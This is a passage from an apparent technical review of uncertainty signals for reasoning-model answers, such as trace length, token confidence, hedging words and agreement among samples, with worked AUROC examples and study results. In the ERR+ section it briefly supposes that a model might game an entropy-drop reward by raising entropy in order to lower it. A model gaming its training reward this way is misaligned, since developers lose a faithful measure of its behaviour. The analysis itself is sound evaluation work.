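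Devic and colleagues warn that length may be a poor signal of whether an answer is right when a model gets most questions wrong. Across their ten datasets, the AUROC of length was higher where accuracy was higher, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 in three reasoning models. But low accuracy can't be the whole reason length works badly. Without reasoning, Althoubi's models got 19% to 24% of their AIME answers right, and length still had an AUROC of at least 0.757 on every open-ended benchmark.

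### What a token count means

Althoubi calls length the least portable of the signals in the study. Its AUROC was lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500 in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. The AUROC for agreement among samples also fell by up to 0.167, but it rose slightly in one model. The AUROC for the probability of the answer held steady or rose in seven of the eight models.

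Length is a plain count, so nothing was fitted on MATH-500 that could then fail elsewhere. Its weaker performance on the other benchmarks shows that MATH-500 is an unusually favourable test for length, partly because its answers are open-ended and half of the other benchmarks are multiple choice. The drop does not show how badly a cut-off chosen on one benchmark would perform on another, which someone using length in practice would need to know.

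A single length cut-off for all models would probably perform badly because their typical lengths differ so much. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-Think-7B writes 6,105 tokens on average and Gemma-3-27B writes 771. A response of 3,000 tokens is therefore about half the first model's average and about four times the second's. Length also varies between modes of the same model. Qwen3-8B averages 5,251 tokens with reasoning on and 1,200 with it off, using the same weights. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same token count can represent different amounts of text.

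The link between length and accuracy also depends on the subject. Within open-ended mathematics, answers with longer traces tend to be less accurate, but the pattern reverses between these two benchmarks: with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B writes 70% more on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond (16,058 tokens against 9,458), yet it is right more often on AIME (72% against 63%). A single length cut-off for both would flag too many AIME answers.

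The length of a reasoning trace is informative only relative to other traces from the same model, with the same settings, on similar questions. Devic and colleagues make lengths relative for their combined score by rescaling them within a dataset. Converting lengths into success rates requires fitting a new curve whenever the model, the effort setting or the type of question changes.

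## How much of these signals is only trace length or problem difficulty?

Trace length predicts errors partly because hard problems take longer, and other signals may predict errors partly because they rise or fall with length. Either effect can make a signal look better than it is at predicting whether a particular attempt is correct.

Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. On the easy one, every trace has 500 tokens and nine of the ten answers are right. On the hard one, every trace has 2,000 tokens and two answers are right. This gives 99 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 72 of them, the right answer belongs to the easy problem and the wrong one to the hard problem, so the right answer has the shorter trace. In two pairs it is the other way round. The remaining 25 pairs come from the same problem and are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is

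(72 + 12.5) / 99 = 0.85

Within each problem it is 0.5, because all ten traces have the same length.

Trace length is still useful here for deciding which questions to trust the model with. Accepting only the answers with 500-token traces raises accuracy from 55% to 90% and keeps half of the answers. But the pooled figure is misleading for choosing among the ten attempts at the hard problem, because picking by length gives a correct answer 20% of the time, the same as picking at random.

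The gap between pooled and within-problem results can be large. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) studied agents, which are models that work on a task over many turns. A score based only on task difficulty, with no information about the run, had an AUROC of 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that used information from the run reached 0.732 to 0.752 pooled, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. Zhou and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all 60 of their combinations of model, test and certainty measure, and it was statistically reliable in 47.

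### DeepConf's score and trace length

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf, a method that uses a model's confidence to drop weak traces before a vote or to stop them early. It starts from the confidence at each token,

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. With k = 4 and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.46, and four equal probabilities of 0.25 give 1.39. The value is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the runners-up then have tiny probabilities.

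Fu and colleagues argue that averaging token confidence over a whole trace can hide a breakdown in the middle. One of their scores therefore averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. Their histograms show some separation between right and wrong traces on several such scores. The data come from 30 competition problems with 4,096 traces each, and the histograms appear to pool the problems, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the separation.

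*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested how much the lowest-average score reflects trace length. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output generated 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, 8,000 in total. Mallappa computed the AUROC within each problem and averaged the results.

To control for trace length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's averages from its traces' scores and log lengths, then fitted a single slope to predict score from log length. Mallappa then computed the AUROC of the residuals, the part of the score that length did not predict.

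| | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of trace length alone | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| AUROC of DeepConf's score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| The same score with length removed (95% interval) | 0.486 (0.372–0.607) | 0.520 (0.463–0.575) |
| Rank correlation of the score with length | −0.53 | −0.75 |

Trace length predicts correctness clearly better than DeepConf's score on MATH-500 and about equally well on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the score is no better than guessing. The model gave both right and wrong answers to only 31 of the 200 MATH-500 problems, so the interval there is wide and a modest signal could remain.

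The first row also shows that shorter attempts at the same problem were right more often, so length doesn't only reflect the problem's difficulty.

No alternative window made the score beat trace length on either test, though a moving average that favours the most recent 256 or so tokens reached 0.684 on MATH-500.

### Why the lowest average falls as a trace grows

The lowest of several values tends to drop as the number of values grows. A trace of 2,048 tokens has one window, while a trace of 6,144 tokens has three that do not overlap. If the three window averages varied independently around the same level, the lowest would on average be 0.85 standard deviations below that level, even with no breakdown.

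The size of this effect depends on how confidence varies along the trace. Mallappa found from the signal's spectrum that most of the variation is slow drift. A moving average over 2,048 tokens does not cancel slow drift, so the windows differ and the lowest one keeps falling. If each token's confidence were independent of its neighbours', averaging would shrink the variation by a factor of √2048, or about 45. All windows would then have nearly the same average, and the lowest would hardly fall.

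Mallappa checked this within single traces by computing the score on the first 2,048 tokens and again on the first 6,144. It fell by 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling each trace's confidence values, which destroys the drift, shrank the fall to 0.15. Mallappa also made a phase-randomized copy of the values by splitting the signal into waves and shifting each one by a random amount without changing its strength. This copy drifts as slowly as the original, but its dips are unrelated to what the model was writing. Its score fell by 1.10 on MATH-500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, more than the real score did. Slow drift alone is therefore enough to explain why longer traces get worse scores.

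This explanation fits MATH-500 better than GSM8K. A trace shorter than the window has only one average, so its score is its mean confidence. Such traces made up 44% of the answered traces on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K. Among right answers on MATH-500, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the lowest average but only −0.08 for mean confidence. On GSM8K, mean confidence itself had a correlation of −0.50 with length, which taking a minimum can't explain.

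The spectrum also contained a small signal that length does not account for. Wrong traces had relatively more variation from one token to the next, and right traces had more variation with a period of about 18 tokens. Mallappa suggests that 18 tokens is roughly a short sentence or one step of an equation, and that right traces may therefore proceed in more regular steps, but did not test this. With length removed, the amount of the fastest variation had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH-500 and 0.549 on GSM8K, though the GSM8K interval just includes 0.5. A trained combination of eight frequency bands reached 0.601 on GSM8K but only 0.509 on MATH-500. Combining the fast-variation score with length did no better than length alone.

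These results all come from one small model at one temperature. Fu and colleagues report gains from DeepConf for models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, mostly on harder problems, and Mallappa does not claim that the method fails in that setting.

### Larger models and padded traces

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Magistral Small, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They excluded responses that were cut off or had no readable answer. On all four benchmarks, the median trace was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, by a factor of 1.33 to 4.79.

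The paper that introduces U-Lens controls for length by sorting the responses into ten groups by token count, computing the AUROC in each group and averaging the results. U-Lens multiplies mean token entropy by a score for how far the model's vector at the end of the trace points towards words for doubt. TokUR, a competing measure, adds small random changes to the model's weights and sums the resulting uncertainty over the tokens.

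| Signal | AUROC, all responses | Loss when comparing similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.686 | 0.162 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.094 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.677 | 0.050 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.669 | 0.044 |
| DeepConf, mean confidence | 0.678 | 0.018 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.018 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.015 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.018 |

The version of DeepConf in this table is the mean confidence, without a window or a minimum. It keeps nearly all of its value among responses of similar length, whereas in Mallappa's audit the mean also lost its value once length was controlled for. The larger models or problem difficulty may explain the difference. Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions, which can vary in difficulty for the model even when the traces are the same length. Their control therefore shows that mean confidence reflects more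 than length, but not that it can distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

Braun and colleagues also lengthened traces without adding information. They took 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded Gemma 4's answer to each with an empty reasoning trace. They then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) and checked that the same answer remained the model's most likely continuation. Since the answer never changed, any change in a score came from the padding.

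Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens, such as TokUR and the total surprisal of the text, rose with every added token. Scores that average over tokens, including mean token entropy, Self-Certainty and DeepConf, moved towards their value for the counting alone. Counting is highly predictable, so the model looked more certain on these scores the longer it counted. Scores read at a single position changed little. The first token's probability stayed almost constant, and the doubt measured at the end of the trace shifted modestly and then levelled off.

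Real reasoning is much less predictable than counting, so the experiment shows how extra text affects each formula rather than how the scores behave in ordinary long traces. It also covers only one model. The problem with averages could still affect traces that get stuck in repetition, because repeated text is predictable whether or not the answer is right.

### Hedging words

Counts of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" mostly track length. Althoubi tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, but after Althoubi removed the part that length predicts, using ranks instead of raw values, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

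A classifier that Althoubi trained on six signals, including length, also made little use of hedging. Its weights for the hedging count ranged from −0.03 to 0.16 across the eight models, compared with 0.83 to 1.97 for agreement among samples.

Correcting for length can go too far, however. For Gemma-3-12B, removing length lowered the hedging count's AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, more likely because of ties than because hedging is a remarkably good sign. If a model rarely hedges, most of its responses have the same count of zero, and subtracting a prediction based on length leaves a score that ranks those responses by length in reverse. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so the reverse ranking would score about 0.107. The 0.474 for Qwen3-8B is therefore best read as no detectable information rather than as evidence that hedging helps.

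Dividing the count of hedging words by the length of the text is a weaker correction for length, and it leaves more of the signal. Althoubi reports an AUROC of 0.611 for the density of hedging words, against 0.815 for the raw count in that comparison. In Mallappa's data, wrong traces had 6.7 words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" per thousand tokens on MATH-500, against 5.8 for right ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 7.7 and 6.9. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* reports that failed H-ARC traces had 0.44 more hedging words per thousand characters than successful ones (interval 0.18 to 0.69), with length and puzzle held constant, but on Cortes the difference was too uncertain to interpret.

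Hedging is therefore slightly more frequent in wrong traces, but most of the predictive value of a raw hedge count comes from length. Devic and colleagues argue that uncertain points in a trace make it longer. If they are right, controlling for length also removes the effect of that uncertainty, and the count would predict errors no better than chance even though uncertainty was the original cause. Controlling for length can show whether a signal adds predictive value beyond length, but not why length predicts errors.

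Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, propose a measure that may depend less on length. They divide the number of hedging expressions h by the number of checking expressions v, such as "verify" or "let me check":

ratio = h / (v + 1)

The ratio is the number of hedges divided by one plus the number of checks, so a trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2, and a trace without hedges has a ratio of 0. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model acted on it. Since both counts tend to grow with the length of the trace, some of the effect of length should cancel. Pandey and colleagues compile separate word lists for each model from 90 of its traces, without using the correct answers.

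Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for trace length, and did better in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. A noisy measure of length should not do better than length itself, so the ratio probably contains some other information. But the study did not compare traces of equal length or several attempts at the same question, so that information could still reflect problem difficulty. When the researchers combined each signal with verbalized confidence, the ratio's lead shrank to 0.790 against 0.775, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

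Trace length may also explain why traces with no hedging in the same study were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. If a model hedged at random, on average once per thousand tokens, a 500-token trace would have a 61% chance of containing no hedge, and a 5,000-token trace would have a 0.7% chance. Traces without hedges are therefore likely to be short, so a fair comparison would be with an equal number of the shortest traces. The share of traces without hedges also ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which provide only summaries of their reasoning.

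### Biased grading and unfinished traces

Length can also seem to predict errors because of how researchers mark the answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examined graders that compare an answer with a reference, including ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. The grader therefore marks a correct answer wrong because it is long, and an uncertainty signal that rises with answer length appears to have predicted an error.

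Grading errors that are unrelated to the signal pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring one signal over another, but errors that depend on length favour some signals over others. Santilli and colleagues compared eight signals under seven graders, using four models and four datasets. Length was competitive under graders based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. The judging models agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers.

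This bias can't explain the mathematics results of Althoubi and Mallappa, who graded final answers by exact match with the reference. It also distorts results for trace length less than those for answer length, as long as the grader sees only the answer. It matters most for older comparisons on free-text questions, where the same text is both graded and measured.

Unfinished traces, which are long and usually count as wrong, are a bigger problem for reasoning models. In Althoubi's data, Olmo-3-Think-7B got 71% of its AIME answers right and reached the length limit on 11%. If all the cut-off responses were wrong, they would make up 39% of the errors, and ranking by length would place them all above every correct response. Length would then have an AUROC of about 0.70 for predicting errors, even if it were no better than chance on the other responses.

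How many responses are cut off depends on the token limit and the test. Althoubi's limit of 32,768 tokens cut off 8% to 11% of the reasoning models' responses on AIME but hardly any on MATH-500. Mallappa's limit of 8,192 cut off 17.7% of traces on MATH-500, so the audit excluded traces without an answer. In the most extreme case, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that 99.45% of one model's responses to a long-form writing test reached the limit of 256 tokens. Nearly all the responses therefore had the same length, which makes it impossible to check the effect of length.

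### Controls for a convincing test

Showing that a signal tracks the correctness of individual attempts, and not only problem difficulty, requires many attempts at each problem. In a good example of this approach, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) sampled 16 traces per question and dropped the questions that were always answered correctly or always incorrectly. It then subtracted each question's average from both the signal and correctness before correlating them. The number of problems with both right and wrong answers limits the precision of this kind of test, so even 8,000 traces can be too few if a benchmark has only 31 such problems.

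The success rate of the other attempts is unsuitable as a control for difficulty within a problem. In the opening example, a right attempt at the easy problem has eight right answers among the other nine, while the wrong attempt has nine. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that this measure ranks every wrong attempt at a problem above every right one, giving a within-problem AUROC of 0, because of how it is computed.

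The study should also report the AUROC of length alone on the same answers, and the AUROC of the new signal with length removed or among traces of similar length. To check that the control worked, the study should then apply it to length itself. *UMAS* (2026), which studies systems of several cooperating models, sorted responses into four length groups and found that the AUROC of length fell from 0.663 to only 0.560 within them. With the ten groups of Braun and colleagues, it fell to 0.524. The study would also benefit from trying more than one correction. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared four and found that the strength of one of its measures depended on the choice. The study could also add the signal to a regression that already contains length and measure how much the prediction improves, as *UMAS* did.

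Finally, the grader must not favour short answers, and the study should state the token limit and how many traces reached it on each benchmark. Results that include these unfinished traces show how well a signal works in use, but a program can detect an unfinished trace without measuring uncertainty. Excluding them shows whether the signal can find errors among answers that look complete.

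## When does a model commit early, with low entropy, to a wrong answer?

A model that had learned from its training data that Chicago is the capital of Illinois would probably settle on that answer in an early layer, reason briefly and give the same answer in every sample. The settling layer, trace length and both kinds of entropy would then not reveal the error, because they detect only errors that come with signs of uncertainty. Similarly, people in the moving-dot experiments were more confident in their fast mistakes than in their slow ones.

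A model can commit firmly to a wrong answer, for example by giving it a probability of 0.95. Process signals mostly measure how firmly the model commits, so they predict errors only to the extent that it commits less firmly when it is wrong.

### Commitment and correctness inside the model

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured the two separately. A model answered a question, then stated its confidence in a separate step. Later, given its answer again, it had to either commit to showing that answer to a fictitious user or abstain by replying "I don't know". The model had no information about this choice when it first answered.

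Kumaran then tried to predict both outcomes from the internal vectors of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, using 2,000 factual questions with four options each. At each layer, one linear probe predicted whether the answer was right, and another predicted whether the model would later commit to it. The probes used the vector just after the answer, before any text about abstaining. As a control, Kumaran repeated the test at the last token of the question. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

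| Position of the vector | Later choice to commit or abstain | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Probes trained on the model's vectors after the answer predict the later choice very well but correctness only modestly. The choice probe beat a combination of the model's stated confidence and answer probability by about 0.12. The correctness probe did no better than that combination, so it found no hidden knowledge of the errors. Gemma 3 27B showed the same contrast.

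Part of the gap is unsurprising, because the choice is the model's own next output, which it computes largely from these same vectors, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The weak relationship between the choice and correctness is more informative. The model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, as did all the models without reasoning that Kumaran tested, but the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points.

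Kumaran also took the difference between the average vectors for high and low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with answer probability. Kumaran then shifted the model's vectors along the remaining direction while the model made its choice. Shifting them towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, so this direction influences the choice.

Verbalized confidence, one of the main alternatives to process signals, has a similar weakness. Across eight models, four of them reasoning models, it predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 on average. For answer probability, the average difference was close to zero.

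Gemma 4 ran without a reasoning trace in these tests, so the probes cannot show how early in a trace a model commits.

### A trace that gives the answer away

Reasoning models often reach their answer well before their reasoning trace ends. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's traces on MATH-500 at points of high token entropy and made it answer from what was left. Dropping the final segment removed 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%.

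Once the reasoning trace contains a conclusion, the model can assign a high probability to the final answer just because that answer repeats the conclusion. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this in models that take images as well as text. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answering directly, the same model prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason. They scored each uncertainty signal by how much the error rate falls as the least confident answers are rejected, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is a perfect ranking.

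| Test | Answer probability: direct / prompted / trained | Agreement among ten samples: direct / prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |
| General-knowledge questions | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| Expert-level questions | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |

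Reasoning made answer probability a worse signal on every test, even where it raised accuracy. On visual mathematics, the trained version got 80.3% of the answers right, compared with 63.6% for the model answering directly. But its answer probability ranked right and wrong answers almost at random. Agreement improved on every test except pet breeds.

Welch and colleagues found that reasoning raised the probability of right and wrong answers alike. An equal rise for every answer would not change their ranking by probability. The ranking must therefore get worse because the rises differ for reasons unrelated to correctness, or because the probabilities crowd together near 1. One such reason is how often the reasoning trace mentions the answer. Answers with more mentions had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers alone.

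For 3,900 general-knowledge questions whose traces mentioned the eventual answer, the researchers masked each mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that stating the answer in the trace inflates its probability. Longer traces tended to come with lower confidence, so length does not explain the inflation.

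*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that in Althoubi's six-signal classifier for Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log probability changed sign when reasoning was turned on. It went from +0.129, which counted a more probable answer as more likely to be right, to −0.176, which counted it as more likely to be wrong. Althoubi's explanation, which resembles that of Welch and colleagues, is that after a reasoning trace, the probability shows how firmly the trace committed to the answer.

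The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the weight applies to responses that are alike on the other five signals, including agreement. When signals overlap, one can have a negative weight even if it is associated with right answers when used alone. With reasoning on, the model also made at most 171 errors in the 4,000 responses used for the fit, and Althoubi gives no intervals for the weights. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative both with reasoning (−0.379) and without it (−0.080), so its sign did not reverse. But all four reasoning models had negative weights, and three of the four others had positive ones.

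Token entropy over a whole trace can also be low when the answer is wrong, as in the long wrong attempts that *AlphaDiana* recorded. Entropy in that study often fell after a tool returned a result, whether or not the final answer was right. Some of the long attempts may have had low entropy because they contained repetition, which is predictable. In one agent program, 36.8% of the wrong attempts on a set of expert questions contained repetitive cycles. *AlphaDiana* does not check whether these attempts had low entropy. If they did, trace length would flag them even though token entropy would not.

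### Wrong answers that agree

Answer entropy and agreement fail when a model's wrong answers coincide. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. Suppose we sample a model eight times on a problem. Two samples give the right answer, 10, while four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. Then C is (4·3)/(6·5), or 0.4, and 12 is the most common answer. If the six wrong samples all gave different answers, C would be 0 and the right answer would be the most common, with only two samples.

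Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 on five tests, with reasoning on and off. The last column repeats the comparison using only problems the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, because reasoning leaves fewer and harder problems unsolved.

| Test | Size | C, reasoning on | C, reasoning off | Difference on shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | +0.084 |
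| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | +0.156 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | +0.134 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | +0.095 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | +0.135 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | too few problems |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | +0.129 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | +0.097 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | +0.124 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | +0.088 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons, and in all nine that could use shared problems. If reasoning had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the probability of all ten results going in this direction would be about 0.001. The comparisons are not fully independent, because every test uses the same two models. The individual differences are also uncertain, with only three of the nine intervals for shared problems excluding zero, so the main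 evidence is the consistent direction.

On the multiple-choice tests, wrong answers coincide partly because there are few of them. Random guessing would give a C of 0.33 with three wrong options (GPQA-Diamond) and 0.11 with nine (MMLU-Pro). The models were far above these levels in both modes. A fixed preference for one option letter could produce high values of C, but it would not explain why C rises when the same model reasons.

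Althoubi also points out that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on the open-ended tests, for example from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This is weaker support because the count includes correct answers. With reasoning on, the model made at most 171 errors, so some of the 339 answers must be right, and the count would drop simply because the model was wrong less often. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the collision index, because an accurate model would keep giving the same correct answer and the grader would keep marking it wrong.

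In the extreme case, the model repeats the same error in every sample. Tan and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. According to Althoubi, they drew fifteen samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same thing as the model's wrong default answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 for other errors but only 0.461 for self-consistent ones.

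These errors have an answer entropy of zero. A correct answer can't have lower entropy, so no signal based on the same samples could score above 0.5 here.

Errors that only partly coincide weaken agreement less as a signal of correctness. With reasoning on, agreement still separated right from wrong answers well. Its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.918 for the 8B model and 0.939 for the 32B model, compared with 0.952 and 0.956 with reasoning off. On the other four tests combined, reasoning lowered the AUROC by about 0.06 in both models, to 0.805 and 0.830.

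Welch and colleagues found the opposite effect of reasoning on most of their tests, perhaps because "no reasoning" meant different things in the two studies. Without reasoning, their model answered directly, which leaves little room for samples to differ. Qwen3-8B still writes out its working on mathematics problems when its reasoning mode is off.

### Training on the signal

Some developers now train models to produce the patterns that accompany right answers. *ETR* rewards token entropy that falls from step to step. A reward for the total fall would depend only on the first and last values, so *ETR* weights each fall by when it happens:

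reward = Σ αₜ(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ), with αₜ = (1 − 0.9^(T−t+1)) / 0.1

Hₜ is the token entropy after step t, and T is the number of steps. In a trace of four steps, the weights for the three changes in entropy are 2.71, 1.90 and 1. If entropy falls from 1.2 to 0.2 at the second step and stays there, the reward is 2.71. If it falls by the same amount at the last step instead, the reward is 1. The method thus directly encourages early commitment, but only in traces that end in a right answer. A wrong answer gets −1 regardless of how entropy changed.

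With this condition, *ETR* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four tests from 58.1% to 68.0% and cut its average output from 8,500 tokens to 2,800. Training with the reward for falling entropy but not the one for correctness produced short traces and lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model on all three mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, accuracy dropped from 43.3% to 23.3%.

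*ERR+* computes a bonus by adding up the falls in token entropy from one token to the next, ignoring the rises, and dividing the sum by the logarithm of the trace's length. Only right answers receive this bonus. A second training stage rewards right answers for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem and penalizes wrong answers for being longer.

Because the reward ignores rises in entropy, a model could earn more by raising entropy and lowering it again. A trace whose entropy goes from 1 to 0, back to 1 and down to 0 again earns about twice the reward of one that falls once. *ERR+* checks for this by comparing total rises with total falls, and the ratio stayed near 1 throughout training. It would stay near 1 either way, because the difference between rises and falls equals the difference between the last entropy and the first, which is small compared with falls that add up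 to hundreds of nats. The second check counts changes of direction, which fell from about 1,013 per trace under ordinary training to 610 with this reward. But the traces also shortened from 2,281 tokens to 1,324, so the number of changes per token hardly moved (0.44 and 0.46). Neither check rules out that the model learned to raise entropy in order to lower it again.

To reduce late hesitation, Jiang and colleagues use the length of the shortest right answer among several attempts at a problem as a reference. In longer right answers, they reduce the reward for high-entropy tokens past that length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote less than half as much on four mathematics tests, and its average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%.

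All three methods improve the models, but that does not show whether entropy or length still predicts errors after training. *ETR* shows that entropy declines more steadily after training, but does not report right and wrong traces separately. *ERR+* does not test whether entropy or length still distinguishes right traces from wrong ones. *ShorterBetter* reports a gap of more than 5,000 tokens between wrong and right responses, but that gap is from before training.

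The prediction that the signals would weaken is therefore an inference. A model writes each trace before the bonus is decided, so it may learn to sound decisive in every trace. The length penalty in *ERR+* would also remove many of the very long wrong traces that make length informative. But if a model can partly detect when it is on the right track, it might learn to be decisive only then, which would make entropy a better signal. Measuring the AUROC of both signals within problems, before and after training, would show whether they weaken.

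### How many errors come without hesitation?

The blind spot is serious only if such errors are common. If s is the share of errors that are self-consistent, and all errors are compared with the same right answers, the figures from Tan and colleagues imply

overall AUROC = 0.461·s + 0.882·(1 − s)

If errors of this kind made up 10% of all errors, the overall AUROC would be 0.84, and at 50% it would be 0.67. A signal can therefore work well on average and still miss every one of these errors.

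The share of wrong answers that a model commits to early, with low entropy, depends heavily on the signal and the test. Cochran's results for Qwen2.5-7B imply that about 41% of its errors on GSM8K came from traces whose answer entropy never rose. On the harder MATH-500, the figure was only about 8%, because entropy rose at some point in most traces. A filter based on Zhao's monotone test would let these errors through.

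The figure is higher when we count the errors that a model commits to. In Kumaran's probe experiment, Gemma 4 committed to 84.7% of its answers. Given the ranges Kumaran reports for accuracy and for the difference in abstention between right and wrong answers, it must have committed to between 70% and 83% of its errors. Other models abstained far more often on the same questions, up to 72% of the time. An error that the model commits to can still have a lower answer probability than a right answer, so some of these errors are detectable.

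High agreement among a model's samples can be a poor guarantee of correctness on hard questions. Kaihua Ding (2026), whose work Althoubi cites, found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. This figure is approximate because the samples came from separate runs by students, who did not record the exact model version.

According to Althoubi's account of Tan and colleagues, self-consistent errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. If other errors become rarer at the same time, self-consistent errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

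## Do the signals help in deciding when to abstain, vote or stop?

A signal can rank answers perfectly and still leave a decision unchanged. Suppose we sample a model eight times on one problem. Three traces give the right answer, 10, each with a confidence of 0.8, and five give the wrong answer, 12, each with 0.6. Every right trace scores higher than every wrong one, so the within-problem AUROC is 1. But if we weight each vote by its confidence, 12 still wins by 3.0 to 2.4. For 10 to win, the right traces' confidence would have to be more than 5/3 times that of the wrong ones. Discarding the five least confident traces before voting would also make 10 win.

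AUROC weights every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, but a decision often depends on a few answers near a cut-off or a few close votes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites an example from Kaihua Ding in which a system used confidence to pass questions between three models of different sizes. The system scored 0.36, while the mid-sized model alone scored 0.40.

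### Abstaining

Whether a system should answer depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth b, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth nothing, the system should answer when

p > c / (b + c)

where p is the probability that the answer is right. If a mistake costs four times what a right answer gains, the threshold is 0.8. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate, but it lowers coverage and discards some right answers too.

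In Zhao's pilot, answering only the problems where the answer entropy never rose along the trace improved accuracy by 5.8 points at 73.7% coverage. The table compares this monotone test with other methods at the same coverage. For self-consistency, the system answered the problems on which the samples agreed most.

| Method | Accuracy on all 300 problems | Accuracy at 73.7% coverage | Tokens per problem |
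|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone test | 63.0% | 68.8% | about 1,500 |
| Shortest traces first | 63.0% | 65.6% | one trace |
| Lowest final answer entropy first | 63.0% | 65.2% | one trace and five completions |
| Self-consistency, three samples | 66.0% | 70.6% | 831 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 65.3% | 69.7% | 1,386 |

Zhao points out that the monotone test used an eighth of the tokens of self-consistency with 40 samples. But self-consistency with three samples was 1.8 points more accurate than the monotone test and used little more than half as many tokens. The accuracy lead is only about four of the 221 answered problems, so it does not show that three samples are more accurate, but the monotone test saves no tokens in this comparison.

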